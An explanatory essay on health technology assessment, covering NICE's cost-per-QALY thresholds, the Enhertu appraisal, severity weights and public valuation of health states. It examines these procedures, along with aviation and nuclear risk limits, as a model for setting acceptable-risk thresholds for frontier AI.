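# Health technology assessment as a model for setting acceptable risk from frontier AI

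## What are health technology assessment and AI risk thresholds?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured evaluation of a treatment, device or test to advise whether a health system should fund it. No health system can pay for everything that works, and HTA is a way to decide what is worth the money, using stated methods that outsiders can check. The US Office of Technology Assessment first described it in 1976, and more than 30 countries now use it, according to *The HTA context*, a guide from the Guidelines International Network. In 2020 the international HTA networks agreed on a common definition, which ISPOR's *What Is Health Technology Assessment?* reproduces. It centres on value, describing HTA as a process that "uses explicit methods to determine the value of a health technology".

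Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and the governments that oversee the companies, face a decision with a similar outline. A model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help a terrorist make a toxin, and somebody has to settle how much added danger is acceptable for the sake of the benefits. Aviation and nuclear regulators write such limits down as numbers. Frontier AI has no agreed number and no agreed procedure for choosing one, which makes the health procedure, with decades of use behind it, a candidate worth testing. (HTA of medical AI products, such as software that reads mammograms, is a separate matter: there the health system is deciding whether to buy a device, whereas the concern here is the danger that general-purpose models pose to the public.)

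### What an HTA body does

Britain's main HTA body is NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new medicines. A separate regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides whether a company may sell a medicine. It examines the trials and judges whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who would take it. Its licence does not oblige anyone to buy the drug. NICE judges whether the gain in health justifies the price, given what else the NHS could do with the money. Economists call the benefit lost by not spending the money elsewhere the opportunity cost. NICE can reject a safe and effective drug because the same money would do more good elsewhere.

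NICE needs a common unit of health to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, so it uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent mix of length and quality of life. Each state of health has a weight on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The weights come from surveys that ask the public how good or bad different states would be.

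Take an invented drug. On current care a patient lives five years at a weight of 0.6, which makes 3.0 QALYs, and the care costs £12,000. On the new drug the patient lives six years at 0.75, which makes 4.5 QALYs, and the cost is £60,000. (Real analyses also discount later years and later costs; this one ignores that.) The cost per QALY is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

(£60,000 − £12,000) ÷ (4.5 − 3.0) = £48,000 ÷ 1.5 = £32,000 per QALY

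Whether £32,000 is too much depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY above which NICE does not normally recommend a treatment. For years NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. On 1 December 2025, the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026 (NICE, 2025). On the same evidence, the invented drug is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expected the rise to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, a small addition to the 70 or so it already recommended, which were 91% of those it evaluated. NICE applies a much higher threshold to treatments for ultra-rare conditions. The threshold is also not the only factor in a decision, because NICE's committees hear from patients, carers and clinicians before they decide.

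The standard HTA threshold limits a treatment's cost per QALY, not its danger. Side effects count as lost QALYs, but a treatment that gravely harms one patient in a thousand and greatly helps the others can still have an excellent cost per QALY. A company can also bring a medicine under the threshold by cutting its price, without reducing its side effects. So £30,000 per QALY has no AI counterpart. The medicines regulator's subject matter is closer to AI safety than NICE's is. HTA is relevant to AI because of its procedure. HTA bodies state a limit openly and apply it to evidence, and the people who lose by it can argue back.

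### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The vocabulary for AI limits comes largely from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on that combination. One example is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper leaves both amounts as X and Y, and choosing them is most of the difficulty in setting a threshold.

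A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or stops a release. Developers can test for abilities directly, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built on such thresholds. A compute threshold is cruder still, because it is based on the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and it places further duties on their providers.

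Compute is easy to measure, even early in a model's development, but it is a poor guide to harm. Capability is a better guide, though still an indirect one, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared everyone else is. People care about the risk itself, but nobody can yet estimate it well, because past incidents are few, the worst events are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute as a first filter and capability as the trigger for safeguards, and they use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. The first step is to choose an acceptable level of risk. The next is to map the pathways from an ability to a harm and find the ability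 at which risk would exceed that level. The capability threshold is set there, along with safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Until risk estimates improve, they want those estimates to inform the decision but not dictate it.

Like NICE's threshold, an AI risk threshold usually applies to a difference. NICE compares a new drug with current care. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase that the model causes. The size of that increase depends on the baseline. A patient's current treatment is known, but the baseline for an AI model could be a world without AI, a world with the models already on sale, or a world that also includes whatever competitors are about to release. If a company may use the last of these, its own model will seem to add very little danger, and every competitor can make the same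 argument.

### Limits on danger in the air and around reactors

The best-known risk threshold is the American one for aircraft. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration to manufacturers of large aircraft, matches the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it would do:

| Class of failure | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest frequency, per flight-hour |
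|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. It is also flexible, because the guidance is not law, an estimate within a factor of three of the figure can pass, and the FAA intends the numbers to supplement engineering judgement. A separate rule requires that no single failure, however unlikely, bring the aircraft down.

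Two exclusions matter when applying the figure to AI. Manufacturers must allow for outside events such as ice, lightning and birds, but not sabotage, and deliberate misuse is a large part of the worry about AI. The FAA also uses no probability for some emergency evacuation equipment. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Even aviation, which people cite as the model of numerical safety, sometimes takes an approach close to that of AI developers who fall back on capability thresholds.

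Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors two risk thresholds in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. For a member of the public, the upper threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and risk above it is "unacceptable". The lower threshold is 1 in 1,000,000 per year, and risk below it is "broadly acceptable", so inspectors need not press for improvements. Between the two, risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law requires operators to reduce risk in this way, but the thresholds themselves have no legal status and serve to show inspectors where to look most closely. ONR also warns inspectors not to let an operator argue that an estimate just above a threshold should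 be revised to just below it, since a small revision on paper "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

### Fact and value in a threshold

The International Federation of Airworthiness has set out the reasoning behind the one-in-a-billion figure. If aircraft systems cause a tenth of accidents, the historical record implies about four such accidents per 10 million flight-hours. An objective ought to improve on the record, so the target becomes fewer than one per 10 million. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the target among them allows each to happen once in a billion hours. The accident record is a fact, and the tenth and the 100 are round estimates, but the step from four accidents to one is a choice. People content with the existing record could have kept the target at four, and more cautious people could have set it well below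 one.

The nuclear figures also combine measurement with value judgment. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the figure for the public. That factor of ten reflects a view about how much risk a society may ask plant workers to bear compared with people who live nearby, and it cannot be derived from measurements of radiation.

The judgement about acceptable risk can also change while the science stays the same. British inspectors have also had a lower line for radiation dose, at 0.02 millisieverts a year for a person off the site. In March 2026 the UK government called that overly conservative, given that the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, and promised an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the industry. It expressly kept the standard scientific model of how dose relates to harm. In July the regulator published a draft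 revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which keeps 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for the risk of death from accidents. The accompanying consultation paper, ONR (2026), puts the lower line for dose at 0.1 millisieverts, five times the old figure, although the panel has yet to report its findings. The regulator gave factual reasons, including how accurately instruments can measure such small doses, but these only help to show which lines are workable, not how much risk a plant's neighbours should bear.

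Regulators set different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Their example near the lenient end is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and their example at the strict end is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, and presumably so do their benefits and the cost of making them safer. These differences may justify part of the gap, but facts alone seem unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000.

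Values also affect how people use a risk estimate, as well as where they set the threshold. An estimate of a rare disaster has a wide margin of error, so someone has to decide whether to act on the middle of the range or the bad end. ONR tells inspectors to take the pessimistic view when a plant only just meets a target. Koessler and colleagues list how to treat uncertainty as one of three value judgements in any AI risk threshold, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how far to allow for the cost of safety measures.

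OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records discussions among experts who met at the AI Action Summit. They described thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and warned that putting a probability on the answer can conceal the value judgements in it. Participants also doubted how far the aviation and nuclear examples apply to AI, because AI models are new, keep changing and have so many uses. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is true, but it answers only part of the doubt. Engineers could start listing the ways a reactor might fail because it stands in one place and does one thing, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

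A company that releases a frontier AI model already makes this judgement, because it accepts some level of risk on the public's behalf, whether or not it has written that level down. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limit. They may well be right, but a regulator would still need a way to choose between one in a million and one in 100 billion, and to justify the choice to people who would have chosen the other figure. Who should make the value judgement for frontier AI, and could they do it legitimately by the procedures that HTA bodies use for medicines?

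## How does a health technology assessment body reach a decision?

NICE's appraisal of the breast cancer drug Enhertu (trastuzumab deruxtecan) went through every stage of the procedure, including an attempted appeal, and ended in a refusal that NICE reversed two and a half years later. The drug binds to HER2, a protein on the surface of some breast cancer cells that helps them grow. The appraisal covered patients who had already had chemotherapy and whose "HER2-low" tumours (those with only a little of the protein) had spread or could not be surgically removed.

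### From the scope to the committee

An appraisal starts with a scope, which sets out which patients the drug is for and what it would replace. NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022; last updated in March 2026) provides for a draft scope, a consultation and a workshop before the scope is final. The choice of comparison matters a good deal, because almost any drug looks good when compared with a poor enough alternative.

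The company then has to identify every relevant study it knows of, including unpublished ones, and supply a systematic review and an economic model. In its submission for Enhertu, Daiichi Sankyo relied mainly on a randomised trial in 557 people. At any given time, patients on Enhertu were about 40% less likely to die than patients on the chemotherapy their doctors had chosen, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the published account of the committee's reasoning. The company's model divided patients among three states (alive with the cancer held in check, alive with the cancer progressing, and dead) and recalculated the share in each every three weeks over 30 years, adding up costs and QALYs.

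An independent academic team, which NICE calls the external assessment group, checks the company's work. The team that reviewed Enhertu noticed that about half the comparison group had received eribulin, a drug the NHS offers only at a later stage of treatment. In response, the company eventually removed the patients whose chemotherapy did not fit NHS practice, along with their counterparts in the Enhertu group. This made the comparison fairer but cut the number of patients by about a third, to 365.

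The larger dispute was over which mathematical curve to use to extend the survival data, because a trial lasts a few years and the model had to cover 30. On the company's curve, Enhertu was still lowering patients' risk of death after more than ten years. The academic team found this implausible, because almost everyone would have stopped the drug and seen their cancer progress long before then. It preferred a curve on which survival fell faster. After three and a half years, however, that curve gave patients on Enhertu a higher risk of death than patients on chemotherapy, so the team capped it to prevent this.

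Both versions went to the appraisal committee, a standing body whose members NICE recruits by open advertisement for an initial term of three years. They come from the NHS, universities and life sciences companies, and include some experts in regulation and some lay members who understand how patients and the public see health care. The first part of a meeting is public. Two company representatives answer questions and correct errors of fact, and doctors and patients who know the condition help to clarify the evidence. The committee then agrees its recommendation in private, with only NICE staff present, who take no part in the decision. Committees normally decide by consensus, and if they vote, the minutes record this.

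The Enhertu committee worked through the model one assumption at a time. The cancer specialists could not say which survival curve was more plausible, because they see very few such patients alive after ten years. The committee chose the academic team's curve, while accepting that it also had limitations. It accepted the company's figures for patients' quality of life after the cancer had progressed, although it thought them high. These two assumptions affected the result most. The cost per QALY was below £30,000 on the company's final assumptions and considerably above that on the committee's.

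HTA specialists distinguish assessment, which estimates a treatment's effects and costs, from appraisal, which judges whether they are good enough and so requires values. In practice the committee needed judgement for assessment too, because no existing data could show which curve was right, and the result depended heavily on that choice. Outsiders can read the reasons for the choice in some detail, but they cannot check the final calculation, because NICE keeps the exact cost per QALY confidential to avoid revealing secret discounts.

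### Consultation, price and appeal

NICE normally consults on a draft only if it is unfavourable, for instance if it refuses the drug or restricts it more than the company and the experts wanted. Stakeholders have 28 days to comment, and NICE later publishes the comments with its replies. After the Enhertu draft of September 2023 refused the drug, the company replaced its group of trial patients with the smaller one. It also assumed that patients would still feel better for six months after their cancer had progressed, rather than 12. Others asked for more weight on the severity of the disease, but the committee did not change the weight because it followed the method of calculation set out in the manual.

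A committee cannot set a price, but it can tell the company the highest cost per QALY it would accept, and the company can then offer a bigger discount. If the new price brings the figure under that maximum, the committee's chair can decide that no further meeting is necessary. The threshold is therefore used to negotiate the price as well as to judge the drug. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the appraisal of Enhertu was on hold from December 2023 while the company and NHS England negotiated. They did not reach a deal, and NICE published its refusal in March 2024. NICE estimated that about 1,000 people would have been eligible for the drug, and it offered to look again, perhaps within weeks, if the companies behind Enhertu lowered the price.

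Organisations that took part in an appraisal can appeal before the guidance becomes final. They may argue that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence submitted. One of NICE's non-executive directors screens each appeal first. NICE sends a point to a panel only if it is arguable and falls within one of these grounds.

The UK Breast Cancer Group, a body of cancer specialists, and the charity Breast Cancer Now appealed on the second ground in their *Joint appeal* (2024), arguing that the company's survival curve was clinically better. The charity's petition gained 140,000 signatures in a fortnight. The director was not persuaded, and the appeal did not reach a panel. He explained in his final letter, NICE (2024), that the appellants had to show that nobody could reasonably justify the recommendation on the evidence the committee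 had, but they were now relying on a report that was still under embargo and that, as far as he knew, the committee had never seen.

The two organisations also thought the severity weight was unfair to people with incurable cancer, but conceded that they could not appeal against it because it was in the manual. An appeal can challenge only how a committee applied the rules. Anyone who thinks the threshold or the weights are wrong has to raise it when NICE revises its methods, or with politicians. This matters for AI because people are likely to argue about where the limit is set at least as much as about how it applies to a particular model.

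Appeals about fair treatment are more likely to succeed. In June 2025 NICE rejected two Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, for the third time. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026) reports that the makers complained they had not had the time or opportunity to respond to parts of the process, such as the NHS's estimate of the cost of giving the drugs. Panels heard the appeals in January 2026 and upheld several of the grounds for each drug, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). A successful appeal sends the matter back to the committee but does not put the drug on the NHS. The committee met again in July to reconsider the cost of the infusions and the effect on carers' quality of life. At the end of that month, NICE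 said that Eisai, which makes lecanemab, had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks, but that Lilly, which makes donanemab, had not, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026).

On 17 September 2026 NICE recommended Enhertu for patients with HER2-low breast cancer, having previously rejected it for them. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) puts the gain in survival at about seven months. Scotland, which has its own HTA body, had approved the drug in 2023. Between NICE's two decisions, the threshold had gone up and NICE had adopted a new set of public valuations of health states, which tends to favour drugs that lengthen life. Because the price is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, but changing the threshold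 and the valuations can evidently change the decision on the same drug.

### What the committee weighs beyond the number

If a drug costs £12,000 more than current care and yields 0.4 more QALYs, its cost per extra QALY is £12,000 ÷ 0.4 = £30,000, the midpoint of NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000.

NICE has no exact cut-off for cost per QALY. Below £25,000, a committee normally recommends the drug, and if it refuses, it has to explain what it distrusts in the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must address how certain the estimate is, whether the drug has benefits that QALYs don't capture, and how the drug would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, the committee can still recommend the drug, but it needs a stronger case the higher the figure is.

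The Enhertu committee decided to accept about £30,000, then the top of the range. It noted in the drug's favour that these patients had few other options and that QALYs might not fully capture the benefits to body image, sexual function and social life. It counted the remaining uncertainty in the survival estimates against the drug. It gave no weight to effects on patients' finances and work, because NICE's standard method leaves them out.

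A second calculation makes the cost to other patients easier to see. Net health benefit is the health a drug provides minus the health the NHS could have provided with the same money:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the NHS could use the £12,000 that the drug costs per patient to gain 0.48 QALYs for other people. The drug gains only 0.4, so each treatment causes a net loss of 0.08 QALYs across the population. At £35,000, the same money would gain only 0.34 QALYs elsewhere, so each treatment produces a net gain of 0.06. For 1,000 patients, changing only the threshold turns a loss of 80 QALYs into a gain of 57.

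NICE also lets committees give extra weight to health gains in severe disease, and one of the weights is 1.2. The 0.4 QALYs then count as 0.48:

| Threshold | QALYs that £12,000 would gain elsewhere | Net health benefit, unweighted | Net health benefit, weight of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| £35,000 | 0.34 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Because the weight does not create any health, other patients still lose 0.48 QALYs at £25,000 so that these patients can gain 0.4. The zero in the table means only that NICE counts this as an even trade. NICE tells its analysts to present the results with and without the weight so that committees can see what they are giving up. It accepts that a recommendation may reduce the population's total health, because it sees a moral case for valuing some gains more than others.

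### How much more severe disease counts

NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose on current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose. The proportional shortfall is that number as a share of the QALYs they could otherwise have expected. A committee uses whichever measure gives the higher weight:

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
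|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 QALYs |

Suppose a healthy 35-year-old can expect 20 more QALYs and a patient of the same age only 1.6. The patient loses 18.4 QALYs, or 92%, and gets a weight of 1.7 on the absolute measure. If a healthy 80-year-old can expect 5 QALYs and a patient of that age 0.4, the patient also loses 92%, but that is only 4.6 QALYs, so the weight is 1.2. The absolute measure favours the young, because nobody can lose 18 QALYs unless they could have expected at least 18. Many people would think this is right and others would not, and a clinical trial could not settle the disagreement.

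In 2022 these weights replaced a rule that favoured life-extending treatments for people near death. Enhertu, which received a weight of 1.2, would have qualified under the old rule, according to the UK Breast Cancer Group and Breast Cancer Now. NICE reviewed the change in September 2024 and found that committees were applying the new weights more widely than the old rule, both to cancer and to other diseases, and that a higher proportion of recommendations were positive. It also said that society values health gains in severe disease highly, but that more research was needed on how much extra weight people would give them. So there is some evidence for a weight above 1, but much less for 1.2 or 1.7 specifically.

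Critics have a more basic complaint, which is that the patients who lose out on care when the NHS pays for a new drug may be severely ill too, as *NICE's new methods* points out. NICE can give extra weight to severely ill patients who would get the drug, but it can't do the same for those who would lose out because it doesn't know who they are. It is hard to see how NICE could fix this without finding out what the NHS actually cuts.

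NICE is most generous to drugs for ultra-rare conditions, which it assesses in a separate programme. The usual threshold there is £100,000 per QALY. If a drug gains each patient more than 10 QALYs over a lifetime, the committee can apply a weight that rises in equal steps from 1 at 10 QALYs to a maximum of 3 at 30 QALYs. A drug that gains 20 QALYs has a weight of 2, so it can cost up to £200,000 per QALY, and the maximum for any drug is £300,000. The committee adds no further weight for severity, because NICE already considers it when selecting drugs for the programme. NICE justifies the higher range by the difficulty of developing medicines for very small groups of patients and gathering evidence on them. This is a reason why such drugs cost more, but whether the NHS should therefore pay more for them, at the expense of patients with common diseases, is a question of values.

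### How committees handle uncertainty

A figure such as £30,000 per QALY depends on many estimates, any of which could be wrong. In a probabilistic analysis, the analyst replaces each estimate with a range of values and their probabilities. A computer then draws one value from each range and runs the model, repeating this thousands of times. The committee can then see the average result and how often the drug would be good value.

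In the simplest case, the drug in the example is equally likely to gain 0.2 or 0.6 QALYs, so it costs either £60,000 or £20,000 per QALY. The average gain over all the runs is still 0.4 QALYs, which gives a cost of £30,000 per QALY and looks acceptable at a threshold of £35,000. But the committee also learns that there is a one in two chance that the drug costs more per QALY than the threshold.

This method captures only the uncertainty that someone has put into the model. The argument over Enhertu was about which kind of curve to use, and varying the numbers inside one curve does little to show whether another would have been better. To compare curves, analysts run the model separately with each one, and the committee decides which run to believe. This is less tidy, but choosing between the runs was the main decision in Enhertu's case.

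When the evidence is uncertain, NICE tells its committees to consider how likely they are to make the wrong decision and what the consequences would be for patients and the NHS. They want better evidence if the drug would have a large effect on NHS resources. They may accept more uncertainty than usual for rare diseases, for children and for innovative and complex technologies, where good evidence is difficult to produce, but this does not excuse a company for failing to do studies it could have done.

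A committee can also postpone its final decision. Under managed access, the NHS provides a medicine for a limited period, paying a temporary price from a special fund, while researchers collect the missing data. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at its current price, and researchers must be able to collect the data within five years. NICE then appraises the medicine again. If NICE rejects it, the NHS does not offer it to new patients. Enhertu was available under managed access for tumours with a high level of HER2 when the committee refused it for HER2-low disease. The arrangement suits a product that the NHS can stop buying, and whose failures mainly affect the patients who take it and the health budget.

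### The two meanings of a threshold

A cost-effectiveness threshold can be based on how much society would be willing to pay for an extra year of healthy life. Economists ask people about this in surveys or infer it from what they pay to avoid danger. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending has used a value of £70,000 per QALY at 2020–21 prices. A threshold can instead be based on how much health the NHS would produce if it spent the same money on something else.

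What people would pay for a QALY can differ widely from what a health service spends to produce one. If the service has a fixed budget, the second amount determines whether a new drug does more good than harm. Suppose people would pay £70,000 for a QALY, but the NHS can produce one for £15,000 by hiring nurses or shortening waiting lists. Buying a drug at £50,000 per QALY then reduces the nation's health, however much people value it. If people are willing to pay that much, that is an argument for a larger health budget. It becomes an argument for a higher threshold only after the budget has grown and the NHS has used up its cheaper ways to improve health.

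In its manual, NICE accepts in principle that the appropriate maximum is the opportunity cost of the programmes a new drug displaces, but says it lacks the information to calculate this. It did not base the range of £20,000 to £30,000 that it used for most of its history on a measurement of what the NHS gives up.

Karl Claxton, an economist at the University of York, and his colleagues (2015) tried to supply the measurement in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold*. At the time, 152 local bodies bought health care for their areas and recorded what they spent on each group of diseases. The researchers looked at how many fewer people died of a condition such as heart disease where spending on it was higher. Areas with sicker people tend to receive more money, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers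 used statistical methods to isolate differences in spending unrelated to need. They then converted the deaths avoided into years of life and then into QALYs, with further assumptions for conditions that impair people's lives but kill few of them.

The central estimate was that the NHS produced one more QALY for every extra £12,936 it spent in 2008. The estimated probability that the true figure was below £20,000 was 89%, and the probability that it was below £30,000 was 97%.

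On that estimate, spending the £12,000 elsewhere would gain 0.93 QALYs, so the net health benefit of the drug in the example is 0.4 − 0.93 = −0.53. A severity weight of 1.2 improves this only to −0.45, and even the highest weight of 1.7 leaves it at −0.25. The drug would need a weight of about 2.3 to break even. Raising the estimate by half to allow for inflation since 2008 brings it to about £19,400, and without a severity weight the drug still loses 0.22 QALYs per patient.

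Later work has mostly supported the same conclusion. James Lomas, Stephen Martin and Karl Claxton estimated a range of £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY in *Estimating the marginal productivity of the English National Health Service from 2003 to 2012* (2019). Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied a figure of £15,000 per QALY to two decades of NICE's decisions in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20* (2025). The drugs NICE recommended had gained patients about 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion. Spending the same money on existing services could have gained about 5 million. On these figures, NICE's approvals caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs across the population, although each approval benefited identifiable patients.

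Paul Barnsley and colleagues (2013) at the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation that the drug industry founded, criticised an earlier version of Claxton's study in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*. They objected in particular to how it inferred QALYs from deaths, because for many conditions the data on deaths are a poor measure of how much good the spending does. Another difficulty is that Claxton's study estimates what the NHS gains from a little more money in general, whereas the threshold should reflect what the NHS gives up when NICE approves a drug. That loss is smaller than the study implies if local managers cut their least useful services first, but it could be larger if they cut whatever is easiest to cut.

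These objections are good reasons to doubt the precision of the £12,936 estimate, but they give weaker support to £25,000. The critics have no better measurement that supports the higher figure, and the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to close the gap. The York estimates also affect how to interpret NICE's calculations of net health benefit, which use £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. If the NHS produces a QALY for £15,000, an expensive drug causes a larger net loss of health than the committee's figures show.

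The argument at least has a factual basis. When the NHS buys a drug, it gives up some amount of health that the money could have provided elsewhere. That amount may be hard to measure, but a threshold can still be too high or too low relative to it. Anyone who sets a limit on risk from AI will need to say what, if anything, would serve as the equivalent standard.

### How other countries decide

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private non-profit body, does similar work in the United States without NICE's powers. Its panels of doctors, researchers and patient advocates hold public meetings and vote on whether the evidence shows that a treatment is better than the alternative, and whether its value for money at the current price is low, intermediate or high. ICER also publishes the price at which a drug would cost $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY or comparable unit of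 health. Insurers and companies can use these findings in negotiations or ignore them. A clear advantage of voting over NICE's consensus is that outsiders can see whether a panel was unanimous or evenly split.

The Dutch National Health Care Institute has used reference values of up to €20,000 per QALY for the least severe conditions, €50,000 for those in between and €80,000 for the most severe. It measures severity by proportional shortfall, so the 35-year-old and the 80-year-old who each lose 92% of their future health would fall into the same tier. Both the institute and NICE give priority to severe illness, but the Dutch limit is four times as high for the most severe conditions as for the least severe, whereas NICE's highest severity weight is 1.7.

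Thailand has an explicit threshold of 160,000 baht per QALY, about 1.2 times national income per head when the authorities adopted it in 2013. The threshold helps officials decide which drugs to add to the national list of essential medicines, which public insurance covers. Officials can also cite the published figure when they ask a company for a lower price. They can make exceptions, and have listed imiglucerase, a treatment for the rare Gaucher disease, at a cost far above the threshold.

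Germany does not use a threshold. A company can start selling a new drug as soon as it has a licence, and for the first six months it sets its own price. Meanwhile, the Federal Joint Committee, which represents doctors, hospitals and health insurers, rates how much benefit the drug adds to existing treatment. The insurers' national association then negotiates a price with the company based on that rating, and an arbitration board sets the price if they cannot agree. Germany still decides how much an improvement in health is worth, but one drug at a time, and no published figure lets patients compare what insurers paid for different groups' health.

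## Whose values enter the assessment, and what do citizens' panels change?

Members of the public influence NICE's decisions in two ways. Researchers interview them about how bad it is to live with various health problems, and analysts use the answers to calculate QALYs. NICE also asks small groups of lay people to discuss questions that QALYs don't settle, such as whether children or dying people should have priority. The interviews affect nearly every appraisal, but it is harder to find decisions that the discussions changed.

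### How the public puts a number on ill health

NICE prefers companies to measure patients' quality of life with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work and hobbies, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels of severity for each of the five. That allows 3,125 combinations, or health states, which researchers write as five digits. A patient in state 11333 walks and washes without difficulty but has moderate problems with usual activities, pain and anxiety.

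The patient's answers do not show whether moderate pain is worse than moderate anxiety, or by how much. Researchers estimate this by questioning the general public, using a method called time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to choose between living in a given state for ten years and then dying, and living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who rates ten years in state 11333 and seven years in full health as equally good would give up three years in ten to avoid those problems, so the state has a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

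Some people would rather die at once than live in the worst health states. For them, the interviewer puts ten healthy years before the ten years of illness and asks how many healthy years alone would be just as good. A person who answers six is giving up four healthy years, as well as the ten years of illness, to avoid being ill. The illness then has a value of (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4, where a value below zero means worse than being dead.

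*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) gives the newest British values for health states. They come from 1,200 interviews that the health economist Donna Rowen and her colleagues carried out in 2023, mostly by video call, with a representative sample of adults from all four nations of the UK. Each person valued ten states, but together the interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 possible states, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the previous set, which dated from the 1990s. Anxiety, depression and difficulty with usual activities now count for more than they did in that set.

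NICE adopted the new values on 27 August 2026. It had earlier rejected a set for England published in 2018 because independent reviewers doubted some of the interviews and the modelling. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied both sets to the same answers from 7,169 adults. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.891 on the new set and 0.885 on the rejected one. The gap was widest among people who described their own health as very bad, who averaged 0.243 on the new set and 0.313 on the rejected one. Both sets came from interviews with samples of the general public. The gap comes from the choice of method and sample, and no external standard can show which figure is right.

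Changing the values can also alter which drugs look cost-effective. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) recalculated the cost per QALY in 39 past decisions. It fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other diseases without lengthening life, such as those for migraine, eczema and psoriasis.

This is because most health states are now closer to full health on the scale. Suppose the value of a state rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A drug that lets a patient live one more year in that state now gains 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that restores a patient in that state to full health for a year now gains only 0.4 QALYs, down from 0.5.

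In April 2026 NICE raised its threshold by 25% at the bottom of the range and 17% at the top. A drug whose cost per QALY has risen by 59% is therefore further from approval than before the two changes, unless its maker cuts the price. The trade association for drug companies found a similar pattern in 71 appraisals, and Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on its behalf that some patients could lose access to medicines. The companies have an interest in saying so, but NICE also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions may be worse off. It defends the change by saying that the new values more accurately represent what the public cares about today, which is a good defence only if the public are the right people to ask.

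### Should the values come from patients?

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whose values should enter the assessment. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles that took a side.

The main argument for asking patients is that they know what the illness is like. Healthy people who read a short description tend to focus on what the illness takes away and the shock of falling ill, and to forget the parts of life that would stay the same. They also underestimate how well patients adapt. A cyclist who loses the use of her legs may take up wheelchair racing, and other patients get better at what they can still do or find new goals. Sweden's HTA body for medicines accepts this argument and prefers valuations from people who have the condition.

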